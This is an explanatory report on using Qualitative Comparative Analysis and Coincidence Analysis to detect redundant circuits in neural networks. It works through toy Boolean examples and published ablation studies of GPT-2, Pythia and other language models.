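# Finding redundant circuits in neural networks with Qualitative Comparative Analysis and Coincidence Analysis

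## Redundant circuits and Boolean causal methods

Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) and Coincidence Analysis (CNA) are methods for working out which combinations of conditions bring about an outcome. Both take a table in which each row is a case and each column records whether a condition held, and return a formula built from "and", "or" and "not". They come from political science and philosophy, and they suit outcomes that have several separate causes, such as when different countries or hospitals reach the same outcome in different ways.

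Neural networks pose a similar problem because they often contain more than one set of internal parts that can produce the same behaviour, a property called redundancy. Researchers usually switch off one part at a time and check whether the behaviour persists. In a redundant network, it may persist in every test, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that none of the parts matter. QCA and CNA seem well suited here because they are designed to list alternative routes to an outcome. It is much less clear whether they would work on a neural network, and nobody appears to have published an attempt.

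### Components, circuits and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers, called activations, through many layers of simple operations. Training sets the weights that govern these operations, and no programmer writes down the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover that procedure by examining the network's internals.

Most of its subjects are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the two main kinds of components in a transformer layer. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and block adds its result to a running total, called the residual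 stream, which later layers read. This makes redundancy easy to achieve, because if two heads add much the same thing to the total, later layers receive it as long as either head is working.

Here, a component is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off or overwrite, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, a learned feature (a pattern of activations that corresponds to some concept) or a connection between two of these. A circuit is a selection of components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Barez and colleagues describe much circuit research as a search for a minimal set of components sufficient to reproduce such a behaviour. There could be more than one such set.

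Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a baseline value and seeing how the output changes. The baseline can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally recommend values from another input. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and values from a related input tend to keep the network closer to its normal states.

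Their example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt, saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its saved Louvre value. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component matters for the difference between the two prompts. This is called noising, which puts corrupted activations into a normal run to show which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts normal activations into a corrupted run to show which are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

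Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a component C fires only when A and B are both working. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Noising A alone has no effect because B still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising suits "and" structures and denoising suits "or" structures.

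Denoising can restore a behaviour by patching a component that could not produce it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head passes "Nobel" along and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Patching the neuron's normal activation into a corrupted run restores "Prize", because that activation already contains the head's contribution. If an experimenter instead ablated everything except the neuron and let it compute from whatever reached it, it would fail, because that contribution would be missing. This report uses this second, stricter test to define a *minimal sufficient set* as a set of components that produces the behaviour with everything else ablated and contains no smaller set that does. When there is more than one such set, each is an alternative pathway.

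### The four-component example

Take a toy network with four components, A, B, C and D, and one behaviour, Y. The behaviour occurs when A and B are both intact, or when C and D are both intact, and never otherwise. In the notation of QCA and CNA this reads

A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y

where \* means "and", + means "or", and ↔ means "if and only if". A capital letter stands for an intact component and a small letter for an ablated one, so that a\*B means "A ablated and B intact". Four components give sixteen possible combinations, which come out as follows.

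| Ablated | Pathway still intact | Y occurs? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A\*B and C\*D | yes |
| A alone, or B alone | C\*D | yes |
| C alone, or D alone | A\*B | yes |
| A and B together | C\*D | yes |
| C and D together | A\*B | yes |
| one of A, B together with one of C, D | none | no |
| any three, or all four | none | no |

Ablating any single component leaves the behaviour Y in place, so testing components one at a time finds nothing. Ablating one component from each pathway stops Y, which gives four *minimal blocking sets*: A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D.

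Denoising also fails here. If the experimenter ablates all four components and then restores one, Y stays absent because each component needs its partner. Denoising reveals the components of a simple "or" gate and noising reveals those of a simple "and" gate, but neither works on an "or" of two "ands" if the experimenter changes only one component at a time.

Testing sets of components instead of single ones helps only if the right sets are already known. Barez and colleagues define a set's necessity as the share of performance lost when it is ablated, and its sufficiency as the share that remains when everything outside it is ablated. In the toy network, the set of A and B has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. A team that found only A and B could report a perfectly sufficient circuit without learning that C and D exist, and the only clue would be the necessity of 0. *Position* (2026),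 a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, similarly argues that patching effects can run through dormant or parallel pathways, so an effect is not evidence that a pathway is the only one.

Neuroscientists have found the same kind of redundancy in animals. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a 2016 experiment on mice preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area of motor cortex in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the end of the preparation period. The joint intervention distinguished a partly redundant system from one that depends on each half.

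### Why single ablations miss redundant causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traced the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which interpretability researchers mostly take for granted. Under this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Researchers test this directly when they ablate a component and check whether the behaviour goes away.

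In the standard problem case, which philosophers call overdetermination, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so its breaking depends on neither throw. Mueller's version for networks has two neurons that both raise the activation of a third, whose activation levels off at a ceiling. Either neuron alone brings the third close to that ceiling, so removing one of them barely changes its activation.

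Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Backup heads, which take over when an experimenter ablates the head that normally does a job, fit this description. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to deal with, since one can find the main head by ordinary ablation, then ablate it and look for whatever takes over. Ordinary ablation reveals the main head only if the backup is imperfect, though, because a backup that made up the whole loss would leave the output unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which compensation was about 70 per cent, which leaves a detectable change.

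In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated real overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects often add up, and ablating a single component can then detect its share. Mueller therefore showed that single ablations can miss overdetermined causes, but not how often this happens. He recommended searching over sets of components, combining ablation with its opposite (injecting high activations where a component's activation is normally low), and building toy networks with deliberate redundancy so that researchers could check a method against a known answer.

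### Causes as parts of sufficient combinations

In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a different account of causation, which fits the toy network. In his example, investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since there also had to be something flammable nearby and nothing to put the flames out. It was also not necessary, since somebody could have started a fire by knocking over a lamp. The short circuit was a cause because it was an indispensable part of a combination of conditions that was enough to start the fire. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

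Component A fits this description. A and B together produce Y, but neither does so alone. The pair is not necessary for Y, because C and D together also produce it. A therefore counts as a cause of Y even though ablating it in the intact network changes nothing. An experimenter can reveal A's effect by ablating C first, after which ablating A eliminates Y.

Baumgartner and Ambühl set out the modern version of this theory in *cna*, their guide to the CNA software package. The theory removes redundancy at two levels. A combination of conditions is *minimally sufficient* for an outcome if the outcome always occurs when the combination does, and this would no longer hold if any condition were dropped. In the toy network, A\*B\*C is sufficient for Y but not minimally sufficient, because A\*B is sufficient without C. A list of minimally sufficient combinations is *minimally necessary* if the outcome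 never occurs without at least one of them, and this would no longer hold if any combination were dropped. The formula A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y meets both requirements.

A formula that passes is still only a pattern of co-occurrence, and many such patterns are not causal. For instance, wet streets always accompany rain but do not cause it. Mueller raises this objection against returning to regularity theories, such as Mackie's. These theories come close to equating correlation with causation, and Mueller doubts that even their more sophisticated descendants would let one get good evidence of a causal relation as opposed to a strong correlation.

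The objection is strong against a table of countries, where the researcher did not decide which countries had which conditions. It is much weaker against a table of ablations, where the experimenter sets every factor. Baumgartner and Ambühl require that causes outside the table stay constant from case to case. This is hard to guarantee for hospitals, but a network with fixed weights and a fixed prompt meets the requirement almost automatically. Each row of an ablation table is a counterfactual test of the kind Mueller favours, and Mackie's theory offers a way to organise the results of many such tests. Ablation tables do share one problem with tables of countries, which is that whether a factor is redundant can depend on which other factors are in the table. Adding a factor can therefore remove an apparent cause from the formula.

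### Causes that do not correlate with their effects

If a cause needs partners before it can do anything, it may show no overall association with its effect. Baumgartner and Ambühl demonstrate this with an electrical circuit: one lamp, L, and four switches, A to D, each of which can be in position 1 or position 0. The lamp is on under three conditions:

a\*B\*D + A\*c\*d + b\*C\*D ↔ L

A small letter now means that the switch is in position 0. The lamp is on in six of the sixteen possible settings. A is in position 1 in three of those six and in position 0 in the other three, and the same is true of B and C, so all three have a correlation of exactly zero with the lamp. D has a weak correlation of 0.26. Yet every switch helps turn the lamp on in some combination. A method that begins by discarding variables uncorrelated with the outcome would discard three of the four causes.

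The same circuit shows why the second round of pruning is needed. The combination a\*C\*D also always lights the lamp, and no part of it is sufficient alone. The second round removes it from the formula because a\*B\*D or b\*C\*D, depending on B, already covers every setting in which it holds.

Looking at whole combinations of factors makes the search large. With n two-valued factors there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible Boolean functions, which is 65,536 for four factors and about 4.3 billion for five.

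How much of this applies to neural networks depends on whether the behaviour is *monotone*, meaning that it never disappears when an ablated component is restored. The four-component example is monotone, but the lamp is not, because flipping a switch to position 1 sometimes turns it on and sometimes turns it off. In a monotone system, every component that matters correlates with the outcome, provided the table is complete and gives each combination equal weight. In the four-component example, Y occurs in five of the eight rows with A intact and in two of the eight with A ablated, a correlation of about 0.38. So for monotone behaviours, the problem is testing components only against an otherwise intact network, and even a crude tally over random combinations of ablations would pick out A. A component that matters can be uncorrelated with the outcome, as in the lamp example, only if some components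 sometimes work against the behaviour. Interpretability researchers have reported some of these, which they call negative components.

### Where the two methods come from, and how far the idea has got

The social scientist Charles Ragin introduced QCA in 1987 to compare a moderate number of cases, such as countries. *AegisShield* (2025), which applied QCA to 15 published case studies in a study of software for anticipating cyberattacks, gives 5 to 50 cases as the typical range, though larger surveys are now common. One example is *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026), which found three alternative combinations of conditions behind students' intention to hide their use of AI, and no single condition necessary for it. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner published CNA in 2009. It rests directly on the refined version of Mackie's theory, and unlike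 QCA it can handle several outcomes at once, including chains in which one outcome causes the next. Baumgartner and Ambühl point to more than 100 applications, with the fastest growth in public health. Topics include cancer screening, patient safety in nursing homes, hepatitis C treatment, and the connection between firearm laws and homicide rates.

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have applied either method to the components of a neural network. Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims about circuits, and its *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* proposes a test that would search over subsets of components for all the minimal sufficient sets, ablate each member within its set to confirm that the set is not sufficient without it, and count how many sets each component belongs to. It writes the result as an "or" of "ands", the same form as the formula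 above. The program that would run this test is, by its own description, a stub that does not yet exist, but Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments* counts it among 58 "runnable" tests. The only date visible on the site is 16 May 2026, on a related page, Mechanistic Validity (2026), and no working version has been found since.

The plan would also need a correction before use, because it treats a component that belongs to only one minimal sufficient set as a critical point of failure with no backup. Each component of the toy network belongs to exactly one such set, yet the network still works after losing any one component. A component is critical when it belongs to *every* minimal sufficient set. The two criteria are equivalent only when there is just one such set.

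The closest work to a finished analysis is *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026). Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons in small language models and overwrote all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one task, the overwriting could change the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then extracted the minimal subsets that changed an answer and, for many questions, found pairs with no neuron in common. The paper therefore has a complete table and a list of minimal sets but not the formula, and it doesn't cite Mackie, QCA or CNA.

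Those separate subsets are alternative ways of *changing* the answer, so they are blocking sets for the original answer and do not by themselves show redundancy. A network with a single pathway, A\*B, has no redundancy but still has two blocking sets with nothing in common, A alone and B alone. To test whether more than one pathway supports the original answer, one would use the same table to find which sets of untouched neurons are enough to preserve "Scar". Yavuz has published the code and the saved results, so trying CNA on those tables may not require any new ablations.

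## What redundancy looks like in language models

The four-component example has two pathways by definition. Researchers have used "redundancy" to describe several different findings in trained language models. Sometimes a spare head takes over when another fails, and sometimes two quite different subgraphs each seem able to do the same task alone. A Boolean method would have to distinguish these cases, and not all of them involve a second pathway.

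### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink, a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). They traced the answer mainly to three *name mover* heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three, the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only about 5 per cent. Other heads, called *backup name movers*, had been largely inactive but started copying the name instead. A year later, McGrath and colleagues saw whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B compensate for one another and called this the Hydra effect.

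Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), measured the compensation head by head. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it turns scores into probabilities, and a head's direct effect is what the head itself adds to that score. For IOI, where the score is the gap between the two names' logits, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) states the measure as

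change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair

If a head directly adds 1.0 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, self-repair is 0.7, or 70 per cent of the direct effect. In the same paper, fine-tuning on IOI examples increased self-repair for name-mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9).

Self-repair can occur without a backup component. Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Once a head's contribution is gone, layer normalisation scales up everything else. They traced another part to neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is ablated. In both cases the score recovers without any other component computing the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition between components is already present in the intact model.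 On IOI, all seven heads that fitted its account were counterweights, meaning heads that oppose the main heads.

Backups and counterweights give the same result when an experimenter ablates only the main head, because the behaviour survives either way. To tell them apart, the experimenter can ablate the second component too. The behaviour should stop if that component is a backup and continue if it is a counterweight. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used a similar idea to find backups in GPT-2 small. It removed the three main name movers, then ranked the remaining heads by how much more their ablation mattered than before. In this ranking, a randomly chosen head from the eight documented backups placed above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. Under ordinary single ablation, the figure was 60 per cent, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

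That is good evidence that joint ablations can reveal backups, though the search began with the main heads already known. The result also doesn't show when a component is active, because a backup that takes over completely gives the same ablation results as a pathway that was running all along.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided having to choose where to look by training networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these 85 could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

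The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in those with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least for up to four functions. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues separated out the last few layers, of only three neurons each, and found 3,209 working circuits in them.

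These are counts of *sufficient* circuits, and most may differ only in components they don't need. In the four-component example, seven of the sixteen possible sets of intact components produce Y, but only A\*B and C\*D are minimal. So 85 perfect circuits could contain many alternative pathways or very few, and finding out would require pruning each circuit. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar small networks, suggests that the distinction between circuits and pathways matters. As its tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway while the number of working circuits grew.

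### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) claim that real language models routinely have several almost separate mechanisms for one task. They searched the roughly 32,500 edges of GPT-2 small, each of which carries the output of one component to a later one. Their method gives every edge an adjustable score for how strongly to keep it, and tunes all the scores together by gradient descent. It looks for a small set of edges that can perform the task with every other edge set to zero, and without which the rest of the network fails at the task.

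After finding a first circuit, R, Chen and colleagues ran the search again with an extra term to minimise:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ p(e), summed over the edges e in R

Here p(e) is the keep score of edge e, between 0 and 1, and |E| is the number of edges in the whole network. Every edge borrowed from R now adds a penalty, so an edge is worth keeping in the second search only if dropping it would harm the other goals by more than that penalty.

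On IOI this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, and both gave the correct name every time. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9 per cent. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent. The penalised search gave similar pairs on eight other benchmark tasks, with overlaps from 5 to 11 per cent.

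The circuits differ less in their components than in their edges. They share 64 per cent of their heads and MLP blocks, partly because each circuit involves about 70 per cent of all components. A Boolean analysis with heads and blocks as factors would therefore show two largely similar circuits, and edges would have to be the factors for the difference to appear.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues raises a more serious problem with treating the pair as alternative pathways. When they removed either circuit alone and left the rest of the network in place, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between two names would give. They treat this as evidence for the circuits, since it means that each one contains what the task needs. But removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges intact. If the second were an independent pathway, the network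 should still be able to do the task, just as Y survives in the four-component example when A and B are gone.

Either both circuits need the 96 edges they share, which would make those edges a common bottleneck, or the second circuit works only when the experimenter also silences other edges that are normally always active and would interfere with it. The second explanation would mean that the behaviour is not monotone.

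A longer series of searches points towards a shared core. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for IOI, with an average of 928 edges and an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Together the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all 20. Running those 11 edges alone still gave an accuracy above 90 per cent. Each circuit therefore contains the same small set of edges, about 1 per cent of its total, that can reach this accuracy without the rest. Chen and colleagues take the small intersection as evidence against a common core, but the low overlap mostly reflects differences among the other 99 per cent.

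### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues then searched all subsets of those 11 edges for the smallest that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. By itself, this chain produced the correct name 86.7 per cent of the time. They also removed every combination of the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

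| Core edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100.0% |
| any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

This is a complete table for three factors, and its formula is easy to read off. With e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the three edges, the model performs the task when at least two are intact:

e₁\*e₂ + e₁\*e₃ + e₂\*e₃ ↔ Y

No single edge is necessary, as Chen and colleagues conclude. But the table does not fit a chain. If the behaviour depended on information flowing through all three edges in turn, cutting any one would stop it, and if it did not depend on the chain at all, cutting two should be harmless. The edges must also affect the answer through interactions with the rest of the network. An accuracy of 31 per cent is worse than guessing, so the damaged model tends to pick the wrong name rather than choosing at random.

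Even when the three-edge circuit works alone, it may not identify indirect objects in the usual sense. An attention head's query and key inputs determine where it attends, and its value input determines what it passes on. The circuit supplies only the value input, so the head should spread its attention evenly across the prompt. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. A name that appears twice should therefore lose about twice as much as a name that appears once, and in IOI the wrong answer is always the name that appears twice. The circuit could score well just by lowering the repeated name's score. This is an inference from the wiring and needs testing, but it shows how a subgraph could succeed at a task by a method that the full model, with its queries and keys intact, does not use.

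The three edges looked indispensable when the search covered all of IOI. Removing them from the 20 circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and when Chen and colleagues barred them from the start, the search found no circuit above 80 per cent. It succeeded only when they split IOI into its two sentence patterns and searched each separately. The split makes the task much easier, because the answer is always the first name mentioned in one pattern and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore answer every prompt correctly by copying the name from a fixed position.

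The overlap between circuits also depends on how closely they have to match the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different search method, Edge Pruning. On IOI, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. At least some of the apparent redundancy therefore comes from setting too loose a standard for what counts as a circuit.

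### Many circuits with one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found circuits that differed a good deal from one another, but they came to a very different conclusion. (Niu is an author of both papers.) The task was to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed control. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

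The searches used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the edges one by one and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches for that band. But the differences hardly affected performance. A circuit from one search did almost equally well on the test data from another, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02. Edges found for only one band also helped on others. For example, edges found only for rare words improved performance on common words nearly as much as on rare ones. These band-specific edges scored zero by themselves.

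The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. They included most of the heads that earlier research had linked to copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search kept finding the same mechanism, with different optional edges each time.

A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one, so a control experiment used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components in six of these models, and the same pipeline detected the difference. This control makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing, but it does not rule out differences at a finer scale, such as features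 inside a component.

Their data still show some redundancy. In the largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of performance, while those that appeared in most conditions recovered nearly all of it. This is probably because some edges are interchangeable, and ACDC keeps one or another depending on the run. A simple example is S\*A + S\*B ↔ Y, where S is a shared part that produces Y together with either A or B. The formula has two minimal sufficient sets, but calling them two separate mechanisms would be misleading because both include S.

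### Removing a circuit and searching again

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a second pathway by deleting the first. The task was to predict whether a sentence would continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". They studied GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

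In each model, Punzo and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then deleted all its edges and ran the same search on what remained. In all four models, the best new circuit reproduced less than 0.05 per cent of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges, new searches reached between 1.6 and 5.6 per cent. The number of edges removed does not by itself explain this drop, because they also removed many other sets of 20 high-ranking edges, and each removal left at least 58 per cent of the effect in place.

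In the four-component example this procedure would work. Deleting A and B leaves C\*D, and the second search finds it. But suppose both pathways also need a shared component S:

A\*B\*S + C\*D\*S ↔ Y

The first circuit is then A, B and S, and deleting it also disables C and D. The animacy circuits may well have such a bottleneck, because the connection from the input to the first MLP block was among their highest-ranked edges and could carry much of the information about the verb.

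The deleted edges still carried activations from the opposite sentence, so they supplied evidence for the wrong kind of word, which could have overwhelmed a weaker backup. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot exclude redundancy spread over a much larger set of edges, or a backup that only a different search objective would find. The result is good evidence against a compact second circuit that shares nothing with the first, but much weaker evidence against redundancy that begins after a shared first step.

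The contrast between Punzo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues' overlap penalty discourages shared edges but still allows them, whereas Punzo and colleagues forbade any sharing. When Chen and colleagues forbade just three edges, their search also failed on the full IOI task.

### Whether the model uses the circuits

A successful search proves that a sparse subgraph can perform a task under the test conditions, but not that the intact model relies on it. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so there are an enormous number of possible 1,000-edge subgraphs. Random circuits are a weak comparison because they only show that a subgraph chosen by chance would fail, whereas the search selects edges by gradient descent. A better control would run the same optimisation on a network known to have a single pathway and count how many "separate" circuits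 it returned.

Chen and colleagues offer a proof that different circuits should exist. If there are more possible subsets of edges than distinguishable outputs, two different subsets must give nearly the same output. With enough subsets, some such pair barely overlaps. However, this counting argument does not depend on what the network has learned, so it cannot show that training produced several mechanisms. It also shows only that the two subsets match each other; Chen and colleagues assume that they match the full model. The proof also treats the edges' effects as additive, which fits poorly with pathways whose parts depend on one another.

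Even the counting argument may fail at realistic scale. For a network of GPT-2 small's shape, the proof defines 156 removable edges, which give at most 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. The proof's upper limit on the number of distinguishable outputs at least doubles with each prompt in the test set. Beyond 156 prompts, that limit exceeds the number of subsets, so the argument no longer guarantees two subsets with indistinguishable outputs.

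Two circuits with no edges in common can also be successive stages of a single pathway. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a small transformer in which each of several cuts across the graph intercepts everything the output needs. Patching normal activations into either the early edges or the late edges restores the behaviour, so someone comparing the two lists of edges could mistake stages of one pathway for alternative pathways. The circuits of Chen and colleagues avoid this error because each has to run from the input to the output with everything else set to zero.

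The search method also makes a large difference to which circuit is found. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods of scoring components across six tasks and five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23 per cent on average, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. Two dissimilar circuits may therefore come from different search methods rather than different mechanisms in the model.

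Li and Subramani also found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were not very specific to individual tasks. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating circuits for other tasks. Many of these components, particularly the MLP blocks, seem to be needed for most tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts made up only about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit.

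That variation can also be mistaken for redundancy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that most searches average over all of a task's examples, which assumes that the model handles them all the same way. Suppose a model uses A\*B for half of the prompts and C\*D for the rest. A search could find both pathways, but they would be redundant only if both worked on the *same* prompt. Here neither backs up the other, so ablating A would ruin half of the answers.

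A more direct test is to ablate the proposed pathways in the intact network. If they are redundant, removing either should leave the behaviour in place and removing both should stop it. The two nearly separate circuits from Chen and colleagues fail this test, because removing either one reduces the model to guessing. Backup name movers fit the pattern better, because the model can still perform IOI without the main heads, and the backups become important once those heads are gone. The three core edges also show the expected pattern one edge at a time, although they do not form separate pathways.

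Both positive cases come from one task in one small model from 2019. In the newer models, Punzo and colleagues found no compact backup, and the copying circuits in Pythia looked like one mechanism with some interchangeable links. On this evidence, a Boolean analysis of a language model is more likely to find a shared bottleneck with a few substitutable parts, as in S\*A + S\*B, than two separate pathways, as in the four-component example.

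## Building a table of cases from ablation experiments

QCA and CNA both start from a table. For a neural network, each row would record one experiment. The last column would show whether the behaviour occurred, and each of the other columns would show whether one component was intact or ablated. The table was given in the four-component example, but for a real model an analyst has to decide which components get a column, what counts as one case and what to put in place of an ablated activation. Each of these decisions can change the resulting formula.

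### Choosing the factors

Each column in the table is a factor, and a model has far too many components to give each one a column. The language models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A complete table with n factors has 2ⁿ rows, so an analyst has to choose a few components or combine many into a few groups.

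Ablating components in groups can hide redundancy. Suppose an analyst of the four-component example always ablates A together with C, as group G, and B together with D, as group H. Ablating either group stops Y, so the formula is G\*H ↔ Y and both groups look indispensable. If G is instead A with B, and H is C with D, the formula is G + H ↔ Y, which shows the two pathways. The remaining pairing, A with D and B with C, also hides the redundancy. An analyst who groups heads by layer may put a main head and its backup in the same group, and would then not discover that one can replace the other.

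Even single components can be too coarse, because each has many outgoing connections, or edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all their copying conditions and ablated all others, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in that set, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. The difference was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A set of components can therefore appear sufficient because of edges outside the selected set.

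Smaller factors also have a drawback, because Li and Subramani's neuron circuits had little in common from prompt to prompt. By contrast, with one of their search methods, heads and MLP blocks that recurred in at least half of the prompts' circuits made up 88.6 per cent of a typical circuit. A formula over neurons would therefore probably hold for only one or a few prompts, while one over heads and blocks could cover a whole task, though many of its factors would be components that most other tasks need too.

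### What counts as a case

The simplest case is one pattern of ablations on one prompt. Researchers usually care about a task rather than a single prompt, but averaging each pattern's results over many prompts can make circuits appear redundant when they are not.

In the earlier model that uses A\*B for half of its prompts and C\*D for the rest, average accuracy is 100 per cent with all four components intact, 50 per cent with only one pair intact, and zero with neither pair intact. If the analyst counts the behaviour as present at 40 per cent accuracy or more, the table is identical to that of the four-component example, and the formula is A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, the same data give A\*B\*C\*D ↔ Y. Neither formula describes any single prompt, because each prompt uses only one of the two pairs.

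Giving each prompt its own rows avoids this, as long as the kind of prompt becomes a factor too. If P stands for the first kind and p for the second, the formula is

A\*B\*P + C\*D\*p ↔ Y

This is correct for every prompt. For IOI, the sentence template is an obvious candidate for P. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families, with systematic differences between templates.

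### What replaces an ablated activation

The table records only that a component was ablated, but zero, mean and resampling ablation change its output in different ways. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling replaces the deviation with another input's, which may push the model toward a wrong answer.

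*Every Ablation Is a Dose* places all three on one scale. Its prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, and the midpoint is the average of a component's activations on the two prompts. In slightly rearranged form, the scale is

dose = (replacement value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the signal that separates true from false, and −1 sets the component to its value on the partner prompt.

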